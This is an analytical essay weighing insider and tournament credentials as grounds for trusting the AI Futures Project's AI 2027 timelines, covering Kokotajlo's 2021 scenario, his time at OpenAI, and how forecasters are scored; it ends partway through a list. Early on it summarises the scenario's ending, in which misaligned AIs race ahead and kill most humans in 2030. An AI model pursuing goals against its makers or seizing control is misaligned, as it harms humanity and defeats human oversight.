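# Insider and tournament credentials as grounds for trusting the AI Futures Project's forecasts

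## The forecasters, their forecasts and the credentials offered

The AI Futures Project is an American nonprofit that forecasts how artificial intelligence will develop. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a long scenario, which it published online on 3 April 2025, in which AI overtakes humans at every cognitive task during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the organisation, used to work on governance at OpenAI. Eli Lifland, who did much of the numerical forecasting, ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting platform when the scenario came out. The authors and their supporters have offered both facts as reasons to take the scenario seriously, but people disagree about how strong those reasons are.

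The forecasts concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary a lot, but here AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to the project's working definition. A forecast of when AI will reach this or a similar level is a "timeline", and a "short" timeline puts the date within a few years.

### The people

Kokotajlo founded the project after he left OpenAI in 2024. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander dates the break with OpenAI to the middle of that year and the start of the project to the summer. The project's earlier legal name was Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. Most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, and one large individual donor.

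*AI 2027* has five named authors. Their backgrounds, mostly as the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gave them around the launch, are these:

- Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI as a governance researcher on scenario planning, and in 2021, before he joined the company, wrote an AI scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*.
- Eli Lifland co-founded Sage, which builds interactive explainers about AI, worked on the research assistant Elicit, and co-created TextAttack, a tool for making text examples that trip up language models.
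- Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard and specialised in AI chips.
- Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and volunteered to make the text readable.

Lifland's ranking comes from the leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a platform that began as CSET-Foretell and was later called INFER. The AI Futures Project's current team page lists him as second, so the "first" in the launch material refers to his rank in April 2025.

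In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a long podcast interview, Lifland described who did what. He wrote the first draft in early 2024, with Kokotajlo "helping a bit" (by Alexander's dating, Kokotajlo was still at OpenAI then). Larsen joined around the middle of the year. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative. Lifland also worked on the story throughout, but towards the end he specialised in forecasting when AI would automate coding and how fast things would move afterwards. Dean forecast computing power and security. The insider and tournament credentials therefore apply to somewhat different parts of the work, though Lifland stresses that the three full-time authors discussed everything together.

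### What *AI 2027* forecast

The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. Through 2025 and 2026 its AI agents improve, especially at programming. By early 2026 they make its research on algorithms 50% faster, so a week and a half of work takes one week. In early 2027 the agents come close to automating coding, and China steals the weights (the trained parameters) of the leading model.

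After that, better AI does more of the AI research, which produces better AI, and so on. AI 2027 calls this loop an intelligence explosion. In the story, it takes about a year to go from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In the one the forecasters thought more likely, OpenBrain races on with AIs whose goals differ from their makers' goals, and in 2030 those AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, OpenBrain slows down a little and switches to a safer way of building AI, and humans stay in control.

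The forecasters chose the year in the title of AI 2027 as roughly their mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. A forecaster's median, the date by which they think AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, can be years away from the mode. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability is only 40% by the end of 2028 and passes 50% during 2029, so the median is 2029. Nearly every AGI forecast has this long tail on the late side, so the median tends to fall after the mode.

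The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later gave its authors' median forecasts. The figures for April 2025 use one more milestone, the "superhuman coder", which is roughly an AI that does the coding work of AI research much faster than a company's best engineers and is cheap enough to run in large numbers.

| Whose forecast | Milestone | Median, April 2025 |
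| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| The published timelines model, in two variants | Superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028 |

Neither man, then, had a median of 2027 when *AI 2027* came out. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the writing began and slipped to 2028 along the way. Alexander explains in the Astral Codex Ten post that they kept the earlier year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, faster than most of what the team expected but too likely to rule out. (The medians have moved again since, mostly later.)

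The scenario's website carries supplements on timelines, the speed of the takeoff after automated coding, computing power, security and the goals AIs might have. The scenario's dates did not come from the timelines and takeoff supplements, which mainly explain the authors' reasoning. Lifland told AXRP that the computing-power numbers went more or less straight into the scenario, but that the timelines and takeoff work came late, when shifting the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The choice of 2027 goes back to Kokotajlo's view in 2024. As Lifland recalls it, Kokotajlo thought that AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, that companies had barely begun to train for those, and that a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough.

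The timelines model involves a lot of judgment too. One variant uses the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs. The forecasters extend the trend in time horizons and estimate how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the trend. If growth is exponential, each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of time. If it is superexponential, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the horizon can rise steeply within a few years. Lifland put 45% on exponential growth, 45% on superexponential and 10% on something slower. He recalls that superexponential growth seemed right to him, but he gave the first two similar weight because he wasn't sure the data supported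 his view and other people disagreed.

The model's two variants gave 2027 and 2028, but he put his own median for the superhuman coder at 2030, because the model might be flawed or incomplete and because other ways of thinking about the problem suggested later dates. He added a year to get to AGI. These adjustments are defensible, since nobody has data on how AGI arrives. But a reader who accepts 2028 or 2031 is largely accepting a person's judgment, so it matters whose judgment it is.

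### How the authors presented their credentials

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* says on its front page that its best guess is informed by "trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI, and previous forecasting successes". The last two are the authors' own credentials. The short biographies further down repeat them, describing Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher "whose previous AI predictions have held up well" and saying that Lifland "ranks #1" on the RAND leaderboard.

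In the foreword to the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) admit that much of the work is guesswork, but add, "our team has an excellent track record in forecasting, especially on AI". As evidence they cite Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and Lifland's standing as "a top competitive forecaster".

In a footnote to the web version, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues identify the successes they meant as the same two, the 2021 scenario and the RAND ranking. Kokotajlo wrote the scenario in August 2021 and joined OpenAI in 2022 (the project's own notes give both early and late 2022), so nothing he learned as an employee there could have made that forecast good. His forecasting record is therefore a separate credential from his time at OpenAI, and talk of "the former OpenAI researcher who predicted all this" conflates the two.

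Alexander pressed the point hardest. His launch post opens with the 2021 scenario and the line "He got it all right", which he immediately takes back in part with a short list of misses. He calls Lifland a "superforecaster". Strictly, the word means someone the company Good Judgment has given that title for a proven record on short-range questions, but people often use it for anyone with such a record.

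Press coverage cited the same credentials. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), an opinion column from the week of the launch, introduced Kokotajlo through his job on OpenAI's governance team, where he wrote detailed internal reports on how a race to AGI might go, and Lifland through his record of accurate forecasts of world events. The description of *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a podcast recorded for the legal site Lawfare, also opens by identifying Kokotajlo as a "former OpenAI researcher". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, a later trade-press article, attributed Kokotajlo's influence partly to his track record.

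The forecasters also gave readers ways to judge the work without trusting them. Their website calls the forecasting task "impossible" and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. It offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed the forecasters' minds on an important forecast, and it invited bets. The forecasters also reported about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The credentials were one of several grounds for trusting the forecasts, but they are the one that a newspaper reader who doesn't open the supplements is most likely to see.

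### Some terms for judging a forecaster

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If a city promises to open a metro line by 2030, and 3 of the last 20 comparable lines opened on time, the base rate is 15%. A forecaster who starts from that figure is taking the outside view, which means reasoning from how similar cases turned out. The inside view means reasoning from the details of this particular line, such as estimating 60% because the tunnels are already dug and the contractor is ahead of schedule. Good forecasters usually do both, for instance by starting at 15% and raising the estimate somewhat because the tunnels are dug.

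The outside view is hard to apply to AGI because there are no earlier AGIs to count. A forecaster has to decide which cases are similar enough, perhaps other big technologies or earlier predictions about AI, and different choices give very different answers. Lifland's extrapolation of time horizons is mostly an inside view.

Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, while insider knowledge is what a person learns by working at an AI company. A forecaster can easily have one without the other. For example, an OpenAI employee who predicts that a project will run late because big software projects usually do is taking the outside view. Extending METR's public chart is an inside-view forecast, and someone with no insider knowledge can do it.

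When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Someone who gives every metro line a 15% chance of delays may be calibrated over the years without ever identifying which lines will be late.

The Brier score also rewards telling the cases apart. For each question, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square it, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. Here are two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, on four questions:

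| Outcome | Anna's forecast | Anna's squared gap | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happened (1) | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Didn't happen (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Happened (1) | 70% | 0.09 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Didn't happen (0) | 10% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Average | | 0.0575 | | about 0.162 |

Ben was closer than Anna on three out of four questions, but his score is almost three times worse because squaring the errors gives a confident miss much more weight. For comparison, someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

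The score can only be calculated from questions that have resolved, and it is more informative when there are many of them. Suppose one person gave AGI by the end of 2027 a 20% chance and another gave it 2%. If it doesn't arrive by then, they score 0.04 and 0.0004. The lower score is better, but one question isn't enough to tell whether 20% was a reasonable estimate. Tournament forecasters earn their rankings on large numbers of questions that close within months or a few years.

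### Three positions

Readers can treat the credentials in three ways. They can give extra weight to the former insider, on the grounds that someone who worked at a leading AI company knows things about the technology's direction that outsiders can only guess. They can give extra weight to the tournament forecaster, because he has a scored record on questions that have since been resolved. Or they can set both credentials aside and judge only the reasoning, which is public, so anyone can check it.

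These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether the people who ended up at OpenAI, or in AI forecasting, got there partly because they already expected AGI soon, or came to expect it from the people around them. The second is whether skill on questions that resolve in months is any evidence of skill on a question that may take decades and has no precedent. The third is how events since April 2025 compare with what the forecasters predicted, now that enough time has passed to check.

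## The case for trusting a former OpenAI researcher

People who give Kokotajlo extra weight point to his forecasting record, his inside knowledge and his willingness to speak his mind even when it loses him money. In August 2021, when hardly anyone outside the field had talked to an AI, he wrote a year-by-year account of how the technology would develop up to 2026, and much of it came true. OpenAI hired him the following year, so he watched a leading company from the inside. When he resigned in 2024, he refused to sign a clause forbidding him to criticise the company, at a cost that TIME put at about $2 million in equity. On this view, an outsider with neither the record nor the access should move some way towards his dates.

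Alexander thought a reader who missed the date on the 2021 post could take it for a rough history of the years since. He exaggerates slightly in Astral Codex Ten when he places the post two years before ChatGPT. The gap was just under sixteen months.

The praise carries more weight when it comes from people who started out disagreeing with Kokotajlo. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk, Collier (2026) calls herself a moderate by instinct and finds parts of *AI 2027* implausible, but concedes that the bullish futurists have been right about AI more often than the moderates. Ajeya Cotra, then a forecaster at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, debated Kokotajlo in November 2023, when her timeline was about three times as long as his. In the debate, published as *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2023), she counted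 him among a small set of people whose views in 2020 had been more correct than hers, both on the way powerful AI would be built and on how fast it would progress.

Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $2 million in equity is good evidence that he means what he says. He kept the equity in the end, according to a copy of his Wikipedia article on doc.surf. But sincere people often get dates wrong, so the case for trusting his forecasts has to rest on his record and on what he learned at OpenAI. He wrote the 2021 scenario before he worked there, so the two should be judged separately.

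### The scenario of August 2021

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, while he was working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote it for a workshop on "vignettes", detailed stories about how the future might go. He first wrote a history of 2022, then the most plausible 2023 he could think of, assuming that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He admitted that he had to make up a lot of the detail and expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

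He put no probabilities on any of it, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. A grader has to decide what counts as a prediction and then whether it came true. In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, Jonny Spicer (2025) did this for the chapters on 2022, 2023 and 2024. He drew 35 predictions from the text and gave each one 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if clearly wrong.

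| Chapter | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Mean score out of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The counts for each year are Spicer's, and the last row and column follow from them. Spicer's totals row has 8 partly right and 6 wrong because of an adding mistake. The post gives the overall mean as 1.43, which would take roughly 21 right, 8 partly right and 6 wrong out of 35 predictions. The difference is small, and on either count more than half of the predictions came true in full. Accuracy was lower for years further ahead, as you would expect if the grading is honest.

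The grading is pretty rough, though. Spicer spent about an hour on it and went mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search. Some items are easy to check, such as the amount of computation in the largest training run, while others are like "the hype is building", and both kinds count the same. Spicer also changed several scores after feedback from Lifland, who was by then Kokotajlo's colleague. (Lifland didn't review every item carefully and doesn't endorse all the scores.)

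People have judged the same predictions differently. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody in 2024 would train anything substantially bigger than the models of 2023. Spicer lists this among the three most impressive predictions, but Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute Collier's judgment. Spicer thought the claim that hype would fade in 2024 was one of the worst in the document, while a commenter under the post thought it was exactly right. Spicer also had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the 2022 and 2023 predictions. Its scores differed from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 points, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 2, though the model couldn't search the web and often lacked the relevant facts.

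A raw score also doesn't measure how hard the predictions were. Spicer tried to account for this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on) and multiplying by correctness. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37. An earlier report by the research group Arb had used the same method on Isaac Asimov's predictions, which averaged 2.50 with a mean correctness of 0.82. But Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, and Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair. It would be more useful to compare Kokotajlo with other people who, in 2021, wrote equally detailed predictions about AI. Kokotajlo challenged his critics to produce such a document. Neither Spicer nor Collier compares his predictions with one, so it's hard to say how much better he did than a well-informed person would have.

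### Two hits and two misses

*What 2026 looks like* predicted that in 2023 the biggest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and would earn that back within a year or so. Spicer rated this one of the best predictions. By the end of 2023, according to Collier, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, and training runs had passed $100 million. Few people in 2021 expected chatbots to make that much money. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had extended the trends in work by Cotra and others on how quickly companies were scaling up their models.

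In 2021 the best-known language model was GPT-3, which just continued whatever text you gave it. That year Kokotajlo predicted that in 2025 making models bigger would no longer be the exciting thing. Developers would instead make them run longer before answering, in "bureaucracies", his word for arrangements in which several AI components pass work to each other and check it. This is a good description of what happened. Companies trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and built systems in which one AI agent calls on others.

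He was wrong about how developers would get there. He expected them to train language models on games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy, and to have AIs matching human experts at it in 2025. An AI called Cicero reached roughly that level in 2022, although Kokotajlo points out that its human opponents didn't know they were playing a machine. The agents of 2025 came from training on maths, coding and web research, with little use of games. Kokotajlo blames himself for not working through the economics, since video games are expensive for a model to process and would bring in little revenue.

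Kokotajlo expected AI to wreck public debate. In his chapter on 2024, political campaigns train models to write whatever polling shows will shift opinion. By 2026 in his scenario, the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda. American Mormons have built a separate internet for a Christian coalition, with its own email client and payment processor.

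The internet did not split on anything like the scale he forecast. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". He explained the miss partly by saying that in 2021 he saw technology companies moderating content in a left-leaning direction and assumed they would continue, but they stopped. Later in the interview he partly took the concession back, saying that AI propaganda might have had as large an effect as he predicted without anyone noticing, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. That's possible, but his forecast of separate internets, the part anyone could check, was wrong, and he can't claim credit for an effect that nobody can detect.

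In the scenario, the chip shortage eases in 2024 because the industry has had time to build "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). Spicer found seven new fabs between 2022 and 2024 on Wikipedia. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier adds that nearly all the factories then under construction were late and that the shortage got worse, especially for fast memory.

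Kokotajlo accepts this miss too, but he and Collier disagree about what to learn from it. She suggested that people with short timelines tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. He called this a myth, saying he had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and there are billions. He had also predicted that self-driving cars would stay out of reach for the time being. Collier answered that she was asking about building things, not how many people use them. Her distinction is fair, but a single forecast about factories can't establish a general bias.

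Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* has an "industrial explosion" in 2028, in which robots build more robots, right after the intelligence explosion of 2027. Spicer's impression was that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts did better on specific technical claims than on wider effects on society, and were if anything too cautious about what AIs would be able to do. So the 2021 record supports him much more on the early chapters of *AI 2027*, where AI agents get better at coding, than on the chapters on factories and governments.

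### Predicting well or looking early

Kokotajlo's account of his method is modest. He told Collier that he started from existing technology and kept asking what the obvious next step was. If a model predicts text well, you can train it to produce useful text, which gives you a chatbot. You can then let the chatbot write notes to itself to make progress on harder questions, and later have several chatbots review one another's work. He says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

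When *AI 2027* came out, one reader found it rather ordinary, close to what well-informed people on social media already expected, whereas Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had been startling. The reader asked Kokotajlo whether his advantage in 2021 was that he predicted unusually well, or that he paid attention to the right things when almost nobody else did and then made fairly basic extrapolations. Kokotajlo replied that the best way to make unusually good predictions is to look where nobody is looking and then extrapolate. He also recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him in 2021 that the scenario seemed about right.

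That recollection slightly weakens the case for trusting him. If staff at the AI companies found the scenario unsurprising, then part of what impressed everyone else was a view insiders already shared. The recollection also implies that Kokotajlo had friends at the companies before he worked at one, so his 2021 forecast may have drawn on their opinions.

Kokotajlo showed real skill in paying attention to AI trends early, and anyone who listened to him in 2021 was better informed for it. But that advantage shrank as others started looking, and by 2025 thousands of people were closely following AI progress and could see the same trends. His record is a good reason to prefer his view to that of someone who has ignored AI, but a weaker reason to prefer it to that of another specialist with longer timelines.

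It is also unclear whether the part of the scenario that came true is evidence about AGI. Kokotajlo stopped the published story at 2026. In a note he added to *What 2026 looks like* after ChatGPT's release, he explained that his median forecast for AGI had been about 2029 when he wrote the story, and that in his unfinished draft AI takes over in 2027. He thought many readers who expected AGI in twenty years or more had accepted the story without noticing where it was heading. In his view, the AIs in his 2026 chapter already have early versions of every ability they need to speed up AI research, and he invited readers to name one that was missing.

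A sceptic could reply that if people with twenty-year timelines also found the story plausible up to 2026, its success up to that point is only weak evidence for Kokotajlo's view over theirs. Suppose a reader initially gives a 10% chance to his picture of AI progress and 90% to a slower one. If the events of 2022 to 2026 were three times as likely under his picture as under the slower one, the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, and the reader should now give his picture 25%. If the events were equally likely under both, the reader should stay at 10%. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement is about how much more likely the events were under his picture than under the slower one.

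When Collier asked how much his record should sway her, Kokotajlo answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the 2021 scenario but more technological changes. The earlier scenario went from text predictors to chatbots to agents. The later one adds AIs that keep learning on the job, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion, which he expects to be harder to forecast.

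### What he did and saw at OpenAI

Kokotajlo left a philosophy PhD program to work at AI Impacts, a research group, and then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, before he went to OpenAI. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, a report for Fortune, Goldman (2024) writes that he joined in 2022 and quit in April 2024, after around two years. On his LessWrong profile, Kokotajlo says he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

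His job title was governance researcher, but in November 2023 he wrote in *AI Timelines* that he was "on a capabilities team", meaning one that works on making the models more capable. In the debate, he drew on what he saw there to estimate that his team could go about ten times faster if it had an AI that worked like a remote engineer at ten times human speed, and that the same was probably true of most of OpenAI's research. He also said that he could see plenty of fairly easy improvements still to make to the algorithms, but was hesitant to go into detail.

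This is the clearest example of inside knowledge bearing on the forecast, because *AI 2027* depends heavily on how much automated coding speeds up AI research. Someone who works next to the researchers can see how much of their week they spend writing and fixing code, and how much they spend waiting for experiments to finish. But his figure was still a guess about an AI that didn't exist. In the same debate, Cotra agreed that better algorithms could bring progress but thought ten times was a lot. She expected the first AIs that looked like engineers to give a smaller boost, and the full effect to come only after people had reorganised their work around them.

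He told Goldman that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he could describe the mood among the staff well. By his count, about 30 people had worked on the safety of AGI, and only about 16 were left by August 2024. He spoke of a chilling effect on people who tried to publish research about risks, and of the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. He also warned that people inside AI companies tend to adopt the views that the majority holds and the incentives reward. This kind of testimony is relevant to the parts of *AI 2027* where company leaders decide whether to slow down, but it has little bearing on the year in which AGI arrives.

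Kokotajlo told Goldman that he "learned a bunch of useful stuff" at OpenAI, but didn't say what. In a note he added to the 2021 scenario, he wrote that his timelines had shortened somewhat since 2021, mostly because of public information rather than what he had seen at OpenAI. He wrote the note early in his time there, so it doesn't cover what he learned later, but his medians didn't move far afterwards either.

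| Date | What he was forecasting | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2021, before OpenAI | "AI timelines", with no definition | about 2029 |
| November 2023, at OpenAI | AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs | about 2027 |
| 2024, around his departure | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025, at publication | AGI | 2028 |

The definitions differ, so small changes in the table may mean nothing. Still, he expected something like AGI before the end of the decade even before he joined OpenAI, and two years there moved the date by perhaps two years. Most of his short timeline therefore predates his time as an insider, which matters to readers who trust it because he was one.

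One lesson he drew during those years was a reason to expect AGI later. In the 2023 debate he conceded that he had been wrong to assume that at least one company would take the fastest route to AGI as soon as it was visible. He now thought tedious engineering work and a lack of conviction at the companies might be the bottleneck over the next five years, and that this delayed AGI by a few years. He didn't say he learned this at OpenAI, though an employee was well placed to notice it.

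Kokotajlo also laid out a dated scenario in the debate, while he still worked at OpenAI. A model better than GPT-4 arrives in early 2024 and can operate a computer by keystrokes and mouse clicks. By the third quarter of 2024 it has become a general-purpose agent, with an impact like ChatGPT's. In early 2026 AI does nearly all the research at its parent company, and superintelligent AGI follows in the third quarter of 2026, a date that has now passed without superintelligence. A reviewer in early 2025 judged Kokotajlo somewhat too aggressive about 2024, though not by a huge amount.

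It would be unfair to grade this like the 2021 scenario, because Kokotajlo called it hastily written and offered it to find out which events would change the other participants' minds. He gave AGI by 2027 a probability of 50%. He did better than Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch, an outsider whose median forecast for automating remote work was 40 years away. The same reviewer, who had moved about halfway from Cotra's view to Kokotajlo's, found that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's typical future. Cotra's own timelines had also shortened a lot. But there is no sign that access to OpenAI made Kokotajlo's short-range forecasts more accurate than in 2021. If anything, he went from slightly too cautious about capabilities to slightly too bold.

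### The 2024 argument for 2027

In 2024, Kokotajlo argued for 2027 on the grounds that AIs mainly lacked skill at long tasks, that companies had barely trained them on such tasks, and that a few more tenfold increases in training might provide that skill. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo also thought no existing benchmark would still challenge AIs after 2027 if the trend continued, and perhaps none after 2026. How much of this could an outsider have known?

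Anyone with a subscription could see that the AIs of early 2024 were weak at long tasks. Cotra had pointed out the previous autumn that agents built on language models failed when testers gave them tasks like setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

Companies don't publish how much they had trained their models on long tasks. An employee on a capabilities team would have a good idea of the figure for OpenAI, and this is the one premise his job probably helped him judge. An outsider could have guessed the same thing from how badly the agents performed, but with less confidence.

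Kokotajlo held the theoretical claim that a modest amount of such training would be enough before he joined OpenAI. It came out of an argument with Cotra over the "horizon length hypothesis", the idea that AIs need far more computation to learn tasks where feedback comes slowly. Balancing a broom gives feedback within a second, while running a company may give it after months. In the version of Cotra's early model that Kokotajlo describes in *AI Timelines*, the computation needed for training is the computation for one second of the model's work, times the number of training examples, times the length of each example in seconds. He recalled that this length was between 10,000 and 1,000,000 seconds for medium-length tasks.

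Kokotajlo thought that developers could do nearly all the training on short examples and add a little on long ones. His figures were 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, plus 100 million tasks that each last a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. If a moment is about a second, the short examples total 10¹⁴ seconds. The long tasks total 10⁸ × 10⁶, which is also 10¹⁴ seconds, so adding them only doubles the total. If all 100 trillion examples had to be of medium length, the total would be between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ seconds, thousands to hundreds of thousands of times more. This assumption about example length can account for a large part of the gap between a short timeline and a long one. By 2023 Cotra had come to think his version was more likely, though she expected more scaling and more tinkering than he did.

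Experiments at OpenAI may have made him more confident about this, but he hasn't described them, so outsiders can't tell. He has instead published an argument that any reader can follow and dispute.

The benchmark argument used only public data, and the experience of Cotra, an outsider, supports it. Around the time of the debate, she began funding new tests for AI agents, made up of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected AIs to reach the ceiling of these tests within two to three years. About a year later, they were on course to do so in roughly half that time, which she cites as the main reason her timelines got shorter.

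But models maxing out benchmarks is a weak argument that AGI is near. People build benchmarks to be a bit too hard for current models, so models tend to max them out within a few years, however far away AGI is. By Cotra's account, MATH, a set of mathematics problems from January 2021, lasted about two and a half years. Someone looking at the tests available in 2021 could have predicted that models would max out several of them by the end of 2024, and AGI didn't arrive in 2024.

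By the time *AI 2027* came out, the forecasters had found better evidence than the 2024 argument in METR's public time-horizon chart. Lifland told AXRP that the chart was the most useful thing they had for estimating when AI would automate coding. A year before publication, his median for AGI was in the mid-2030s. It fell to about 2031 after METR released its data and he had worked on the forecast. He had been working with Kokotajlo for over a year by then, but his median was still three years later than Kokotajlo's.

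### How quickly inside knowledge ages

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, almost a year after Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. By then, anything he knew about unreleased models had largely lost its value, because OpenAI had released newer ones. The o3-mini model that Spicer used for grading dates from January 2025, nine months after Kokotajlo left.

METR's measurements indicate how quickly AI has been improving. Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that the leading AI could complete coding tasks of about 14 hours half the time, up from perhaps 2 hours a year earlier, an increase of 2.8 doublings. If AIs improved at only half that pace in the year before the scenario was published, the models Kokotajlo had seen at OpenAI were by then more than one doubling behind the models that any subscriber could use. In late 2026, the models he saw are two and a half years old.

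Knowledge of a company's plans stays useful for longer, but it also goes out of date. Kokotajlo told Goldman that in 2022 there had been a plan to test AI for long-term risks, get voluntary commitments from companies, and use the results as a template for legislation. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California AI safety bill, and he called this "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. Someone who left OpenAI in 2022 and forecast its behaviour from what colleagues were saying then would have got this wrong.

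A former employee can keep up with the company through friends. Kokotajlo still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI in 2024, and in his 2026 interview with Collier he passed on one OpenAI employee's opinion that the product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users subscribed. Remarks like this are useful as leads, but a reader can't check who made them or how much that person knew.

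Confidentiality makes the checking harder. Kokotajlo refused the clause against criticising OpenAI, but TIME reported that he was still bound by confidentiality agreements. He is free to say that the company is reckless, and he can't publish the internal results that might show how close it is to AGI. So if such results influenced his median, they did so out of sight, and a reader has to take them on trust. The restrictions were tighter while he worked there. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI limited how far he could speculate in public and that the promised sequel to the 2021 scenario never appeared in those years. (Kokotajlo gives another reason for the gap, which is that he found an AI takeover difficult and confusing to write about.)

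People outside the frontier labs also have the hands-on experience that readers hope to get from an insider. In early 2025 Cotra wrote that she now defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, because they understand the arguments and also work with the most capable AIs every day. Neither organisation builds frontier models, but their engineers' knowledge is current, and they can publish much more of it than a former OpenAI employee can.

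## The case for trusting a top tournament forecaster

A tournament record avoids most of the problems with insider knowledge. INFER, the platform on which Lifland ranked first, asked questions that people could answer from public information. It graded the answers by formula and published the scores. Spicer, by contrast, had to judge whether "the hype is building" had come true when grading Kokotajlo's scenario.

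The argument for giving Lifland extra weight is that a timeline is a set of probabilities spread over future years, and he has a strong record of putting probabilities on uncertain events. He did this repeatedly on INFER, in competition with hundreds of other people. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) told members that they could neither delete a forecast nor withdraw from a question, so his bad forecasts stayed on the record. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to others, measured over many questions so that luck matters less. Lifland fits that description, and he also did well outside INFER. According to Samotsvety, his forecasting team, by September 2022 he stood second in a 2021 Economist tournament and first in another contest on Metaculus, a separate site with its own scoring system.

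A supporter could also point to the timelines forecast, where he gave equal weight to a growth trend he found less convincing and set his own median later than his model's dates. A forecaster who has lost points through overconfidence might well learn to make such adjustments.

Good human forecasters are also hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* extrapolated the trend in language models' accuracy and estimated that the models would match superforecasters around May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

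All this makes Lifland's probabilities more trustworthy than those of a clever person who has never tracked their accuracy. How much more depends on what INFER measured.

### How INFER scored its forecasters

INFER began as CSET-Foretell at a Georgetown University research centre, moved to a laboratory at the University of Maryland, and ended up at RAND, an American policy research organisation. A company called Cultivate Labs built the platform. It also built Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site run by the company that awards the superforecaster title. The two sites ranked people by the same kind of number, the relative Brier score, and Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023) sets out the calculation:

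1. Each day, the site works out a Brier score for your current forecast, which stays in force until you change it.
2. It subtracts the median Brier score of everyone who has a forecast on that question that day.
3. It averages these differences over the days on which you had a forecast, then multiplies by the share of the question's days that you covered.
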